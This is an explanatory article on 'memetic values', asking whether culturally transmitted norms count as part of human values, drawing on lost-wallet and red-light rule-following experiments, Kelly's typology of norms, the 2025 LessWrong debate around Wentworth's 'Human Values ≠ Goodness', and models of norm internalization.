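# Memetic values: whether culturally transmitted norms are part of human values, and how cooperation and trust make them adaptive

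## What memetic values are and what the question asks

Memetic values are values that people learn from one another, including from parents, teachers and friends, and through scripture and films. Examples include the rules against stealing and breaking promises, and the duty to respect one's elders. Writers on human values disagree about whether these are among a person's real values. Some treat them as outside pressure on what the person really wants, while others include them, partly because many such rules help strangers cooperate and trust one another.

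Nobody is born knowing that a finder should return a lost wallet. Parents teach this rule, and *Randomized studies in China* (Hung, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) reports that local people in China mention a civic-education song about handing in lost property. Yet many adults who find a wallet seem to want its owner to have it back. Is that wish the finder's own value, or a rule that other people instilled?

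The wish is at least strong enough to measure. *Moral concerns override desire to profit from finding a lost wallet* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2019) describes an experiment in which researchers handed in 17,303 wallets they pretended to have found. They gave them to staff at banks, museums, hotels, police stations and similar places in 355 cities across 40 countries. Staff contacted the owner about 40% of the wallets that held no money and 51% of those that held $13.45. Economists and other experts had expected the money to tempt people into keeping it. The rate rose to 72% when the wallets held about $94, though Scientific American reported that the team tried this sum in only three countries, and that the study cannot show what passers-by do with a wallet on the street. Witnesses and security cameras made no difference. In follow-up surveys, people said that keeping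 a wallet felt like stealing when it held more money. Fear of getting caught explains this pattern poorly, and greed would produce the opposite one. It is still unclear whose value is at work, because people also learn from others what counts as stealing.

China had the lowest rate in that experiment, 7% for wallets without money. Hung and colleagues suspected the method was partly responsible, because the only contact on the card was an email address and ordinary Chinese citizens seldom use email. When they put a code for the messaging app WeChat on the wallets instead, 59.3% of finders in Shanghai and Beijing got in touch. The two designs differ too much to compare directly, but the result is a reason not to infer that people lack a value just because they didn't act on it. Their online participants also had mixed motives: concern for the owner, dislike of being a thief, civic duty, and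 the suspicion that the wallet was a scam.

### Memes, norms and values

A meme is an idea, rule or practice that passes from person to person by teaching or imitation. The biologist Richard Dawkins (1976) coined the word in *Memes*, a chapter of *The Selfish Gene*, because he wanted a term for a unit of cultural transmission that sounded like "gene". His examples included tunes, catch-phrases, clothes fashions and ways of making pots.

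Memes may not behave enough like genes to support a science. Dawkins admitted to being on shaky ground about copying, since a scientist who passes on an idea nearly always changes it a little. He also saw no obvious answer to how many memes a symphony contains. The annotated bibliography *Memes, and Related Ideas about the Evolution of Culture* (1999) lists a 2005 paper by Bruce Edmonds that blames the gene analogy for the field's lack of substantive results, and work by Nicolas Claidière and Dan Sperber, who argue that imitation explains why a practice spreads but not why it stays the same. For example, if each learner has a 95% chance of copying a practice correctly, the chance that it passes through twenty learners unchanged is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Traditions often last much longer than that, so something besides copying must keep them stable.

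The psychologist Susan Blackmore replies in *Gene and Meme* (2024) that whatever people copy is a meme, whether they copy it faithfully, like printed text, or loosely, like a gesture, and that the likeness to genes was never the main idea. This definition keeps the word usable, but a term that covers everything people copy explains little by itself. That weakness matters little for memetic values, because the dispute about them requires only that people take values from those around them and that some values spread more than others. Neither claim depends on exact copying or distinct units.

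A norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group learn, follow and enforce on one another. Examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) include rules against theft and promise-breaking, and rules about how close to stand to someone in conversation. Children learn many norms without deliberate teaching. Enforcement ranges from disapproving looks and gossip to ostracism and violence. Norms are memes because they pass between people, but some memes, such as tunes, are not norms.

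"Value" is the hardest of the three words to define. Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* found no satisfactory definition of human values and offered a psychological one, in which values are mental representations that encode the brain's value function, roughly its estimate of how rewarding things are. Everyday speech uses the word both for what people desire and for the principles they endorse. A reader commenting on John Wentworth's essay *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025) separated these senses by contrasting "What do you value?" with "What are your values?". The reader has no desire to buy groceries for a sick friend and finds the errand mostly annoying, but has considered the value of helping sick friends and endorses it. Similarly, someone holding a stranger's wallet may want the cash but believe in giving it back.

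The phrase "memetic values" comes from another comment under the same essay. A memetic value is one that a person holds, or that others tell them to hold, because it was passed down through culture. The definition is deliberately broad enough to include both rules a child has adopted as her own and rules she doesn't take seriously, so it leaves open whether such values are really hers.

### Four ways to have a rule

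The philosopher Daniel Kelly draws finer distinctions in *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*. He classifies norms by their place in a person's mind rather than by their content, so the same rule can be a different kind of norm for different people.

Kelly's main example is a driver who loves speed but keeps to a limit of 55 miles per hour to avoid a ticket. If the limit rises to 80, or she reaches a stretch of road she knows is unpoliced, she accelerates. For her the limit is an *incentivized* norm, one she follows only to gain a reward or avoid a sanction. Her motive, perhaps fear of the fine, depends on enforcement rather than on the rule itself. An *internalized* norm is one that a person follows as an end in itself, even when no reward or sanction is in prospect. People usually follow such a norm without deliberating, and Kelly adds that they often have to suppress the urge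 to comply in order to break it.

People can also *merely know* a rule. A basketball fan may know the professional rule book by heart but never play, and a historian may know every custom of ancient Sparta without feeling bound by any of them. *Avowed* norms are rules people impose on themselves, usually after reflection, such as to stop drinking or to write in a journal for half an hour a day. Kelly thinks these probably rely on different psychological mechanisms from the norms people absorb from their group.

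In the wallet example, the scheme distinguishes people who do the same thing for different reasons. One receptionist hands the wallet in because her manager is watching, another because she would feel like a thief if she kept it, and a third because she once lost her own and resolved always to return other people's. An observer can tell the first two apart only when the manager is away. A visitor who has only read about the custom may do nothing.

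In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) tested whether people follow a rule when breaking it harms nobody and brings no penalty. Participants, alone and anonymous online, started with 20 money units and lost one every second until they had moved a circle across the screen to a finishing line. A red traffic light stood on the way, and the instructions stated that the rule was to wait for green. Between 55% and 70% of participants waited, although waiting cost them about half of what they could have earned.

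Not all of that is internalized rule-following in Kelly's sense. The researchers asked other participants what they would do depending on how many people followed the rule or disapproved of breaking it. About a fifth said they would follow it in every case, and about three in ten would follow it once enough others did so or disapproved of breaking it. So besides the fine and the rule itself, some people are motivated by a wish to do what others do or expect. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri bases her account of norms on such expectations, and Kelly and Davis argue in *Social Norms and Human Normative Psychology* that her approach and their own are largely compatible.

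### The problem that cooperative norms solve

Many norms ask people to give something up for others, and a small game shows why a group might want them. In the version that *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* describes, four players start with 20 money units each. Each decides how much to keep and how much to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and split it equally among all four, whatever each has paid in. A player who contributes *c* therefore ends with

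20 − *c* + 0.4 × (the sum of all four contributions).

A unit in the pot is worth 1.6 units to the group but only 0.4 to the person who gave it up. The table shows the results when every player gives either everything or nothing.

| Players who contribute | Each contributor ends with | Each free rider ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
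| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

A free rider is someone who benefits from others' cooperation without contributing. Whatever the other three players do, a player earns 12 more units by free riding than by contributing: 44 instead of 32 if the others all contribute, and 20 instead of 8 if none of them do. So a player who cares only about money contributes nothing. If all four reason that way, they end with 20 units each, instead of the 32 they would have had if all had contributed. In *The determinants of trust*, Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024) used this standard game, with 10 units per player, in representative samples from six countries.

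A norm of contributing can close the gap in more than one way. If free riders are certain to be fined more than 12 units, free riding becomes a losing choice, but someone has to detect them and pay to fine them. An internalized norm can work without fines if keeping the money feels bad enough to outweigh the 12 units. Returning lost wallets has a similar structure, spread out over time. The finder gives up some cash, the owner recovers the cash along with keys and cards, and most people will at some point be the owner. People seem to underestimate how well this norm already works, since wallets are returned about twice as often as people expect, according to the University of Oxford (2025) in its summary of that year's World Happiness Report.

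### Adaptive for whom?

Calling a culturally transmitted norm adaptive means that a selection process favours it, but the claim is incomplete until we specify who or what benefits. Biologists faced the same problem with altruism, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2009) defines as behaviour that lowers the fitness of the individual and benefits others. Such behaviour may be bad for the altruist but good for the altruist's group, or for copies of the same genes in relatives. With cultural norms, the beneficiary could also be the meme itself.

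| Beneficiary | A norm is adaptive for it when | Returning a lost wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | people who follow the norm leave more copies of their genes | Doubtful, since the owner is usually a stranger |
| Person | following the norm pays, so that people who try it keep to it | Costs cash now, may earn a good name |
| Group | groups with the norm outlast or outgrow others, or others imitate them | Makes it safer to deal with strangers |
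| Meme | people take up and pass on this norm more than its rivals | Short, easy to teach, fits in a song |

Philosophers of biology distinguish replicators from interactors, which helps to order the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* explains that replicators are the things that get copied, while interactors, such as an individual deer, interact with their environment and do well or badly in it. Genes and, on Dawkins's view, memes are replicators, while people and groups are interactors.

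The four do not always coincide. In the game above, a player who contributes when the other three do loses 12 units by doing so, while the group as a whole gains 12. A norm can therefore be adaptive for a group but not for any member who loses by following it. A rule of celibacy for priests means they pass on fewer copies of their genes, yet the rule has lasted for centuries. Dawkins explained the persistence of belief in God by its psychological appeal, and insisted that its "survival value" meant value for a meme among other memes, which need not bring any advantage to genes. Blackmore concludes more generally that a meme may help its carriers, harm them or do neither, since helping them is only one of the ways it can spread. In the extreme case, parasitic memes spread because they are good at being copied, and do nothing for the people who carry them.

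### Three questions in one

The question of whether memetic values are part of human values combines at least three questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

*Is the value psychologically real?* A value is psychologically real if it moves the person at all, rather than being something they only repeat. Deciding this requires evidence like that from the red traffic light and the lost wallets.

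*Is it the person's own?* Ownership takes more than motivating force. Many smokers, for example, have real cravings that they don't want to have. Philosophers disagree about what else ownership requires, such as the person's approval on reflection or the right sort of history. "I learned it from others, so it is not really mine" is an argument about ownership, and it needs a further premise that values learned from others cannot belong to the person who has them.

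*Is it worth holding?* A man who grew up in a feuding family may want revenge, conclude after careful thought that it is his duty, and still be wrong. A norm may also bind someone who doesn't care about it. Lovett compares families in China, where older relatives may press adult children about their relationships, with families in England, where they usually stay out of it. Lovett doubts that either set of relatives acts wrongly, and concludes that social norms can create moral obligations that would not exist without them. The claim that a norm is worth holding because it is good for the group addresses this question, but it covers only one of the four beneficiaries. Someone who accepts it still has to explain why that benefit should outweigh the burdens the norm places on the people who follow it, or on outsiders.

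## The 2025 dispute over whether goodness belongs to human values

On 2 November 2025 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, posted *Human Values ≠ Goodness* on the discussion forum LessWrong. He argued that what people call goodness differs from what they actually value, and that they should follow their values. The forum's staff featured the essay, which one critic called the worst such decision that year. Much of the debate that followed concerned norms that people learn from others and then come to care about, which don't fit neatly into either of Wentworth's categories.

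### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth thinks that outside mathematics, nobody can simply define "goodness" as "human values", because people still bring in the ordinary associations of both words. So he begins by looking at how people use the words and where they got the ideas.

Wentworth uses "values" to mean the goals inside a mind, the things that feel worth acting for. People can't observe these goals directly, and sometimes realise in hindsight that they cared about something less than they thought. He thinks the best guide is the attraction or longing a person feels when imagining something, which he calls "yumminess". He feels it strongly for a great night of dancing, favourite dishes at particular restaurants and a mathematical theory of the internal structure of minds, and more weakly for sitting alone on his balcony, watching the city at night.

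Wentworth learned about goodness in another way, from parents, teachers, religious figures, books and films that told him it was good to share, to clean up after himself, to follow rules and not to pick his nose. He thinks such messages spread for different reasons. "Don't steal" helps build a society in which people trust one another, so everyone has a reason to teach it to others. People who are easily disgusted promote cleanliness to people who are less so. He suspects that obedience and respect for elders are taught because they are convenient for parents and teachers, and some messages are political. All the messages have in common is that people tell other people to value these things. Wentworth therefore calls goodness a "memetic egregore", using an occult term for a being that arises from the shared thoughts of a group.

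Goodness and values overlap. For many people, love for a child, a partner or God is the strongest pull they feel and a large part of what they call good. When the two conflict, being told what is good rarely changes what people feel, because they have little control over what attracts them. Many societies have told gay men not to desire men. The desire usually remained, and the men felt ashamed of it, or hid it and were lonely.

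Wentworth warns against throwing out all of goodness. His example is "Albert", an imaginary man who does so and follows whatever attracts him at the moment. If Albert has little empathy, he cheats whenever it is convenient, and high-trust communities exclude him. If he is bad at planning, he is broke within a few years. Ignoring authority may put him out of work or in prison, and ignoring hygiene may make him ill. Wentworth invokes Chesterton's fence, the maxim that nobody should tear down a fence before finding out why someone built it. He advises people to check which pieces of goodness are useful, comply with those that serve their values in the long run, and drop the rest.

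Under this advice, most of goodness is a means to other ends. A person who feels no pull towards honesty should still be honest, but only for its benefits, much as the driver in Kelly's example keeps to the speed limit to avoid a ticket.

### Values that are both learned and felt

Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI alignment, replied that Wentworth's essay left out a class of values, and he gave a 12-year-old girl as an example.

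- She feels strongly that a crop top with giant sweatpants looks great, an idea she took from older teenagers and celebrities. This is a societal norm that she has internalized.
- Her parents tell her that kindness is a virtue, and she rolls her eyes. This is a societal norm that she has not internalized.
- She likes to arrange her pillows in a certain way before she falls asleep, and has never told anyone about it. This is a desire that she holds independently of any norm.

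Byrnes thought Wentworth had contrasted the parents' lesson with the pillows and had denied that anything like the outfit exists. The girl copied the style from others, but her enthusiasm for it is real, and she would be insulted to hear that she only likes it because she is copying.

Wentworth agreed that the style belongs to her values insofar as the style itself attracts her. If she mostly feels social anxiety or a longing to be liked, she values being liked, and the outfit is a means to that. He also agreed that a thing is truly part of someone's values once it triggers the right feelings, whether or not memes helped to put it there. He said the same about a harder case, Communists who yearned for communism so much that they endured torture for it. He added that people usually want to avoid having their values overwritten like that, but have no particular reason to undo it once it has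 happened.

With this concession, Wentworth gives up the inference that a value isn't really someone's own because they learned it from others. The test is whether the person feels the value now. Awkwardly, this means that an ideology that completely captures someone's feelings has a better claim to be one of their values than a modest principle they have thought about and merely agree with.

A commenter who was apparently Jan Kulveit, another AI alignment researcher, criticized the argument at greater length. The commenter preferred the term "memetic values" because goodness is not one egregore. Different ideologies promote different, often contradictory values and compete over what people will call good. The commenter also objected to how Wentworth classifies values. Human values have many origins, including the body's regulatory systems, memes, incentives and philosophical reflection.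 They also take different forms in the mind, such as bodily sensations, feelings whose workings a person can't inspect, and explicit verbal beliefs. Wentworth contrasts felt values, which are defined by their form, with learned values, which are defined by their origin. The commenter compared this to dividing computers into laptops and machines that run Unix.

| | Felt as a pull | Held as a principle |
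|---|---|---|
| Learned from others | The girl's taste in clothes | Helping a sick friend, for someone who finds the errand annoying |
| Not learned from others | Her way of arranging pillows | A conclusion that someone reaches alone, by reflection |

Wentworth's "values" are the left-hand column and his "goodness" is roughly the upper row, so the girl's taste in clothes belongs to both and the private conclusion belongs to neither. This overlap is harmless when the terms only describe things, and Wentworth had already said that love falls under both. But advice to drop one category and follow the other would require the girl to both drop and follow her taste in clothes. The concession to Byrnes solves her problem by using the feeling to decide, but it doesn't help with values that people hold only as principles.

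The commenter also denied that felt pull is free of culture. Breeding changed what dogs want, and the commenter argued that culture has domesticated humans even more thoroughly over many generations. The commenter called a reader who starts to follow felt pull and believes it to be free of memes "deeply confused". The comparison with dogs is only an analogy, but a second commenter made a similar point from ordinary learning alone, that social feedback, imitation and stories keep retraining what a person finds attractive. If so, when Albert shuts out goodness he loses both useful rules and much of what would have shaped his later desires. Wentworth can accept all this, given his concession, but it weakens his advice to judge the messages by the feelings, since the messages helped to produce the feelings.

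Memes can also steer people without changing their desires. The same critic, apparently Kulveit, gives the example of a creed that promises its followers sexual rewards in the afterlife. A believer only acquires a new belief about how to get what he already wanted. Introspection wouldn't reveal the error, because the desire is genuine and only the belief is wrong.

The commenter called memetic values an important part of human values, "at least my reflectively endorsed values", and gave two reasons for endorsing them. Many make groups work better by helping people to cooperate and trust each other. Others may be bargains across time. Perhaps parents would choose not to have a child if they knew that it would be expensive, unruly and disrespectful, in which case respect for elders is one of the conditions of being born. This suggestion is speculative, and an unborn child can't agree to a bargain.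 The commenter did not defend every meme, and granted that some serve an ideology while harming its followers. The commenter also found it plainly suspicious when a message urges people to sacrifice their lives to spread it.

### Norms that people accept but do not feel

After the concession, the clearest remaining disagreement is over values that a person endorses but doesn't feel. For example, someone may endorse helping sick friends but find it annoying to shop for them.

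Wentworth has a partial answer, because in reply to a different comment he distinguished ends from means and said that a sensible person works on things that don't attract them now in order to have more of what attracts them later. The shopping could be such a means if the reader longs for the friend to recover or for the friendship to last. Many dull duties probably fit too. But the distinction doesn't cover someone who also feels little about the outcome and helps because they think they should.

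Other commenters doubted that felt pull measures even ordinary desires well. One commenter reported caring a great deal about having a room to sleep in but feeling almost nothing when thinking about it. Another observed that a new relationship feels more exciting than the same relationship ten years later, although the older one is worth more. Felt pull seems to respond to novelty and to things people lack, and much less to things they are sure of keeping. A third commenter suggested counting fear and disgust as signals too, which would account for the bedroom, because most people would dread losing it. Counting guilt might then account for the sick friend. But Wentworth, discussing the girl's clothes, had excluded feelings that are mostly social anxiety, and guilt about letting down a friend is hard to separate from worry about what the friend will think.

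One reader proposed a different test, in which values are whatever guides a person through trade-offs. A father may have warm feelings about saving his son and about saving ten strangers, but those feelings don't show what he values until he has to choose. The reader added that people usually settle such choices by reflection, and that through culture they learn summaries of other people's reflection. By this test, anyone who regularly shops for sick friends despite the annoyance values helping them. However, the test is too broad, since fear of a fine can also settle a choice.

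The problem also arises in reverse. Commenters cited an addict's craving for heroin and a sadist's enjoyment of cruelty as pulls that might not deserve to guide anyone. Felt pull is good evidence that a value is psychologically real, but in both cases Wentworth also uses it to decide which values are a person's own. His critics think that this depends at least partly on what the person approves of.

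The dispute is partly about words. Byrnes remarked that Wentworth's "values" are closer to what most people call "desires", and almost everyone would agree that desires differ from goodness. But better terms wouldn't settle what the reader with the sick friend should do. Wentworth's view implies that the norm matters only as a means to something the reader wants, while his critics' view implies that it has some importance in itself.

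### Whether feelings are enough for cooperation

One commenter agreed with Wentworth that the distinction was important but thought he had missed that much of goodness serves to get people to cooperate, which helps others get what they want. A clever person can opt out and benefit while leaving everyone who follows the rules worse off, like the lone free rider in the four-player game. Every Albert in the essay loses by ignoring goodness, but the commenter asked about an Albert who gains by ignoring it while someone else is harmed.

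Wentworth replied that most people feel bad when they cheat others and enjoy seeing others do well, so this Albert would usually be acting against his own values. He would tell the rare person without such feelings that he wishes them luck in fulfilling their values but will try to stop them, because he wants other people to fulfil theirs too. Another reader found this incoherent and preferred that society trick sociopaths into behaving well. Wentworth answered that he considers it deeply wrong to mislead people about their own values, and that deception for a good cause tends to backfire.

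The first commenter had a darker view of human nature, arguing that most societies thought wars of conquest were glorious, that slavery and serfdom were common, and that people usually disposed of orphans until early Christians built the first orphanages. The commenter thought that empathy as strong as today's comes mainly from generations of moral teaching and probably wouldn't last without it, because people have too many ways to cheat and come out ahead, and are too good at excusing themselves. On this view, moral teaching has to make people cooperate even when they don't want to.

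Wentworth countered that messages about goodness spread for many reasons besides preventing cheating, so goodness tracks cooperation no more reliably than feelings do. Wentworth asked why people shouldn't drop most of it and work directly on stopping cheating. The commenter disagreed with the comparison, saying that their sense of goodness often tracks what is good for others, while their feelings mostly track what is good for themselves. They likened moral teaching to a radio station for which anyone may propose a better programme. If everybody stopped listening, they argued, something else would have to restrain cheats, and they doubted that police and money would be enough.

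The historical examples support both sides. Societies that glorified conquest also taught people what to value, so these cases show moral teaching failing to protect outsiders at least as clearly as they show feelings failing. The orphanages are better evidence for the commenter because a new teaching seems to have changed what people did, but one example can't show that empathy depends on teaching in general. The red-light experiment by Gächter and colleagues doesn't settle the dispute either, because its participants had all grown up with moral teaching, so it can't show how people would behave without it.

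Another participant pointed to restraints that need neither feelings nor moral teaching: cheats can't reliably escape enforcement, small groups notice and remember them, and people achieve far less alone than together. These are good reasons for Albert to behave while others can see him, but not when he finds a wallet on an empty street.

Nine days after the first essay, Wentworth (2025) complained in *Rejecting "Goodness" Does Not Mean Hammering The Defect Button* that readers kept mistaking his view for a licence to cheat. He compared the dispute to old debates about religion. His imaginary theist argues that low-trust societies are bad places to live even though they have laws against theft and murder, and that societies work much better when most people share a faith and don't cheat even where they could get away with it. The atheist doesn't contest this, but answers that people can have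 the useful parts of a religion without accepting the whole. Wentworth says the same of goodness, though a commenter, Trinley Goldenberg, doubted that anyone can pick out the good parts so easily. Wentworth doesn't rest his case on law alone, but he disagrees with his critics about whether the restraint that law can't supply requires goodness as people now teach it.

### Accepting the distinction and keeping goodness

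Abram Demski took a position between the two camps in *In Defense of Goodness*, published on 19 November 2025. He agrees that goodness is distinct from a person's values, and he doesn't object to calling it a memetic egregore. He rejects only Wentworth's advice to cast it aside, which he says doesn't follow from the distinction. The memetic-values reply, by contrast, disputes the distinction itself.

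He has found a real gap in Wentworth's argument. If goodness and a person's values differ in the way Wentworth describes, they will sometimes conflict, but it doesn't follow that the person should side with the values. That conclusion also needs the premise that felt pull ultimately determines what someone ought to do. The premise would be especially doubtful if goodness were a standard that holds for everyone, because a person's lack of feeling for such a standard would be no argument against it. Demski's essay seems to lean toward this view of goodness. *Legitimate Deliberation*, an essay of 27 November about what makes reasoning trustworthy, cites Demski's essay for a notion that is "more global" and doesn't vary from person to person.

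A commenter under *Human Values ≠ Goodness* noticed the same missing premise and stated an opposing view, admittedly without much argument. The commenter held that feelings should guide action together with principles, laws, promises, assigned duties, public debate and advice from other people. In this view, people should criticize and improve all of these by the standards each already contains, without treating feelings as the final judge.

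Wentworth's best defence of the premise is in his replies, where he wrote that everyone has to treat something as evidence about what is valuable, and that he would be very wary of using messages that spread for reasons unrelated to what is valuable. The worry is reasonable, since messages about goodness can serve the people who send them. But it also applies to feelings if years of such messages have trained them.

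*Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics*, an essay written partly in response to Wentworth, raises a more general concern about confidence in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. The essay supports developing new ideas but advises against relying on them where the stakes are high, just as programmers shouldn't rely on a new encryption scheme before experts have reviewed it thoroughly. The staff member who had featured Wentworth's essay agreed that such claims deserve less confidence, but replied that people still need some ethical framework for daily life.

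## How a norm taught by others becomes a person's own motive

In Byrnes's example, a 12-year-old adopts a fashion from older teenagers and dismisses her parents' lesson about kindness. She learned both from other people but came to care only about the fashion. Learning a norm and caring about it are therefore separate steps, and researchers understand the first much better than the second.

### How children pick up rules

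Suppose a small boy sees his aunt find a purse in a park and hand it in at the café. To learn a norm from this, he has to realise that she is following a rule and work out what it is. The rule could be about purses, lost property in general, or how to behave in parks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich in which people learn and follow norms through two mental mechanisms. An acquisition mechanism detects signs of a norm and infers its content. An execution mechanism stores the norm, detects when it applies, and motivates the person to comply and to punish people who don't. Sripada and Stich think the mechanisms are innate and the norms are learned, which would explain why all known societies have norms but not the same ones.

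Children sometimes infer a norm after seeing an action once, and when left to themselves they make up rules and teach them to others. They often treat what is merely usual as what is right. In one series of studies in the United States and China, children and adults who learned that a group usually did something thought worse of members who didn't. Children also copy steps in a demonstration even when they recognize that the steps are unnecessary, and criticize other children for skipping them. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that copying unnecessary steps benefits the population as a whole, because eager copiers pass on norms and skills more reliably.

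Children also start enforcing norms early. How well they understand words about rules at 18 months predicts how much they enforce norms at two and a half. They also feel more warmly towards someone who objects to a violation than towards someone who lets it pass. Adults in experiments will pay to fine people who contribute too little, and doing so tends to activate the brain's reward circuitry. In daily life, adults rarely confront offenders and mostly gossip about them or avoid them instead.

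At some point the boy may also feel guilty about keeping a purse that nobody saw him find. *How we learn social norms* treats internalization as the third stage of learning a norm, but notes that it is still unclear how the mind stores the new norm. The rule might join the person's existing moral values, be stored as a fact about what most people do, or serve as a default for uncertain situations. After moving to a town where everyone kept the purses they found, the boy would go on handing purses in if the rule had become one of his moral values, but would stop if he had stored it as a fact about what most people do.

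### Where the motive gets its force

A learned rule doesn't affect a person's behavior unless something makes them want to follow it. Kelly describes four views of what this motivation could be, without choosing between them.

On the first view, norms motivate people through basic emotions such as anger, disgust and shame. The mind pairs each new rule with an emotion, which affects how the person reacts when someone breaks it. If the emotion is anger, the witness is worked up and inclined to confront the offender. The second view adds other sources of motivation, such as desires and the urge to imitate. A person might comply with a rule out of the urge to imitate and enforce it out of anger. The third view, inspired by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, holds that emotions and the motivation to follow norms are both built from simpler pleasant and unpleasant feelings. On the fourth view,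 normative motivation is basic, so a rule can motivate someone without any other feeling.

Kelly suggests testing the fourth view by looking for the same motive in other animals, as the philosopher Peter Carruthers did to argue that curiosity is basic. The evidence from other animals is thin. Female chimpanzees in the Taï Forest who move to a neighbouring group adopt its nut-cracking tools, even when their old tools worked better. They conform, but this doesn't show that they represent a rule or think anyone ought to follow it. The motive could also be basic but recent, in which case only humans would have it, and researchers would first have to rule out every other source of motivation. The borrowing views are therefore easier to support for now. Even if a person's wish to return a wallet grows out of guilt and sympathy, it is still a real motive to return it.

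Byrnes proposes that norms could get their motivating force from what he calls "Approval Reward". He thinks the human brain has an innate reward system that makes it pleasant when friends or people we admire seem to feel good about us or what we are doing, and unpleasant when they seem to feel bad about it. Imagining their reaction produces a fainter version of the same reward. Byrnes guesses that a typical person turns their attention to how they look from the outside perhaps 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing, and that this is what we call pride.

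The proposal would explain why children copy some people's norms and not others'. Thirteen-year-olds want the approval of 17-year-olds, not 40-year-olds, so they copy the older teenagers and ignore the adults. It would also explain why people sometimes follow norms when nobody can find out. Byrnes compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, where knowing that the spider can't escape doesn't immediately remove the fear. He expects the effect to be weak in some cases, and argues that people who are confident of getting away with something will often do it.

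Approval may even affect which desires people regard as their own. Byrnes imagines someone who likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If his friends admire walkers and laugh at readers, he will probably see the walks as what he really wants and the reading as a bad habit, and the reverse if they admire readers. Reflection may therefore not separate a person's own values from those of their friends, because the friends may have influenced the reflection too.

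One reader objected that a desire for approval can sustain punishment but not start it. If nobody punishes dishonesty, punishing a liar won't show anyone that you value honesty. Byrnes replied that punishment could begin with ordinary conflicts, such as Alice getting angry with her sister Beth for pushing for sushi when Alice wants pizza. People learn from many such cases that anger shows what someone cares about. Someone can then impress an admirer of honesty by getting angry at liars. This is plausible, but the whole account is speculative. Byrnes traces the reward to small groups of cells deep in the brain that, as far as he knows, nobody has identified.

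If he is right, Wentworth's view that the girl's clothes are only a means if she mostly longs to be liked needs qualifying. A reward can train someone to like a thing without being the reason they now like it. Approval may have caused her to find giant sweatpants attractive, and she may now like them for how they look.

Compliance can also come before the motive. *Modelling social norms* describes a model by Sergey Gavrilets in which a person's own view of how much to contribute, *p*, changes after each round:

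*p*′ = *p* + *k*₁(*x* − *p*) + *k*₂(*X* − *p*) + *k*₃(*G* − *p*).

Here *x* is what the person just did, *X* is what the rest of the group did on average, and *G* is what an authority recommends. The first adjustment represents cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own view. A newcomer might think that contributing 20% is enough, but give 80% to avoid a fine. If the others give 90%, the authority recommends 100%, and each *k* is 0.1, her own standard rises from 20% to 41% in a single round. In Kelly's terms, an incentivized norm is becoming an internalized one. However, the model assumes that this happens, and the speed depends on the values chosen for *k*.

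### Obeying a pointless rule

The red-light experiments by Gächter and colleagues had 14,034 participants in all, most of them Americans recruited through Amazon's online job market Mechanical Turk. Waiting at the light cost participants money, and going hurt nobody. In the first experiment 70% waited. The share fell to 58% among people who first had to answer questions about how much they would earn by waiting or by going. So some of the obedience was habit, which weakened once people thought about the money, but a majority still waited.

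When a grey area and a cross replaced the light, about 60% waited for the cross to disappear, so familiarity with real traffic lights doesn't explain the result. Students in a Nottingham laboratory behaved similarly.

A later series added ordinary reasons to obey, one at a time. The last column comes from separate participants, who said what they would do if others showed different levels of obedience or disapproval.

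| Added to the task | Waited | Would wait whatever others did or thought |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55% | 27% |
| Breaking the rule cancels a $1 donation to the Red Cross | 61% | 39% |
| The same, with a 10% chance of losing all earnings | 62% | 41% |
| The same, with a 90% chance of losing all earnings | 78% | 57% |

The small risk of punishment made almost no difference. The large risk led more people to wait, but the increase was smaller than the share who waited with no external reason to. Other people's behaviour mattered more than the small risk of punishment. In a repeat of the original task, 77% of people waited at the light when they saw nobody else, compared with 55% of those who watched six others jump it. *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following* (Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues, 2025) also found that seeing violations leads to more of them.

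About 23% of participants in the combined data would wait whatever others did, and Gächter and colleagues treat this share as a lower bound on intrinsic respect for rules. Participants had only just met this rule, so they can't have internalized it during childhood, but they brought with them a general readiness to follow rules. That fits the idea of a mind prepared to take up norms, though it doesn't show much about how deeply people hold a particular value such as honesty. People prone to shame were also more likely to wait, which suggests that part of the motive comes from an existing emotion.

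The experimenter stated the rule, so some people may have followed it just to oblige the experimenter. Gächter and colleagues answer that rules are by nature demands, and that they wanted to study how people respond to demands. Their samples are narrow, but in a different task, where people lost money by putting balls into the bucket that the rule prescribed, obedience averaged 56% across five countries.

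### Why selection would favour minds that internalize

Internalizing norms looks like a bad bargain for a person's genes. Someone who follows norms only when it pays can enjoy the same benefits and skip the sacrifices. The economist Herbert Simon proposed an answer in 1990, based on what he called docility, a readiness to learn from other people and accept their advice. Docile people gain *d* in fitness (roughly, in surviving offspring) from useful lessons that they could never have worked out alone. They can't check every lesson, so they also accept some that cost them *c* and benefit others. If everyone starts with fitness *X* and receives an equal benefit *B* from the altruists' behaviour, then

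docile people have *X* + *d* − *c* + *B*, and the rest have *X* + *B*.

The shared benefit cancels out, so docility spreads as long as *d* is greater than *c*. If useful lessons add 5 and altruistic ones take away 2, docile people are still 3 ahead. The argument assumes that they can't tell the two kinds of lesson apart, since anyone who could would follow only the useful ones.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism* (Gintis, 2003) turns this idea into a model with both genes and culture. One version of a gene lets people internalize norms but lowers their fitness by a small fraction *u*. A useful norm, such as hygiene or planning ahead, multiplies the fitness of those who internalize it by 1 + *t*. Internalizers therefore have higher fitness overall if (1 + *t*)(1 − *u*) is greater than 1. Gintis's simulations used *t* = 0.3 and *u* = 0.05, which gives internalizers a 23.5% advantage.

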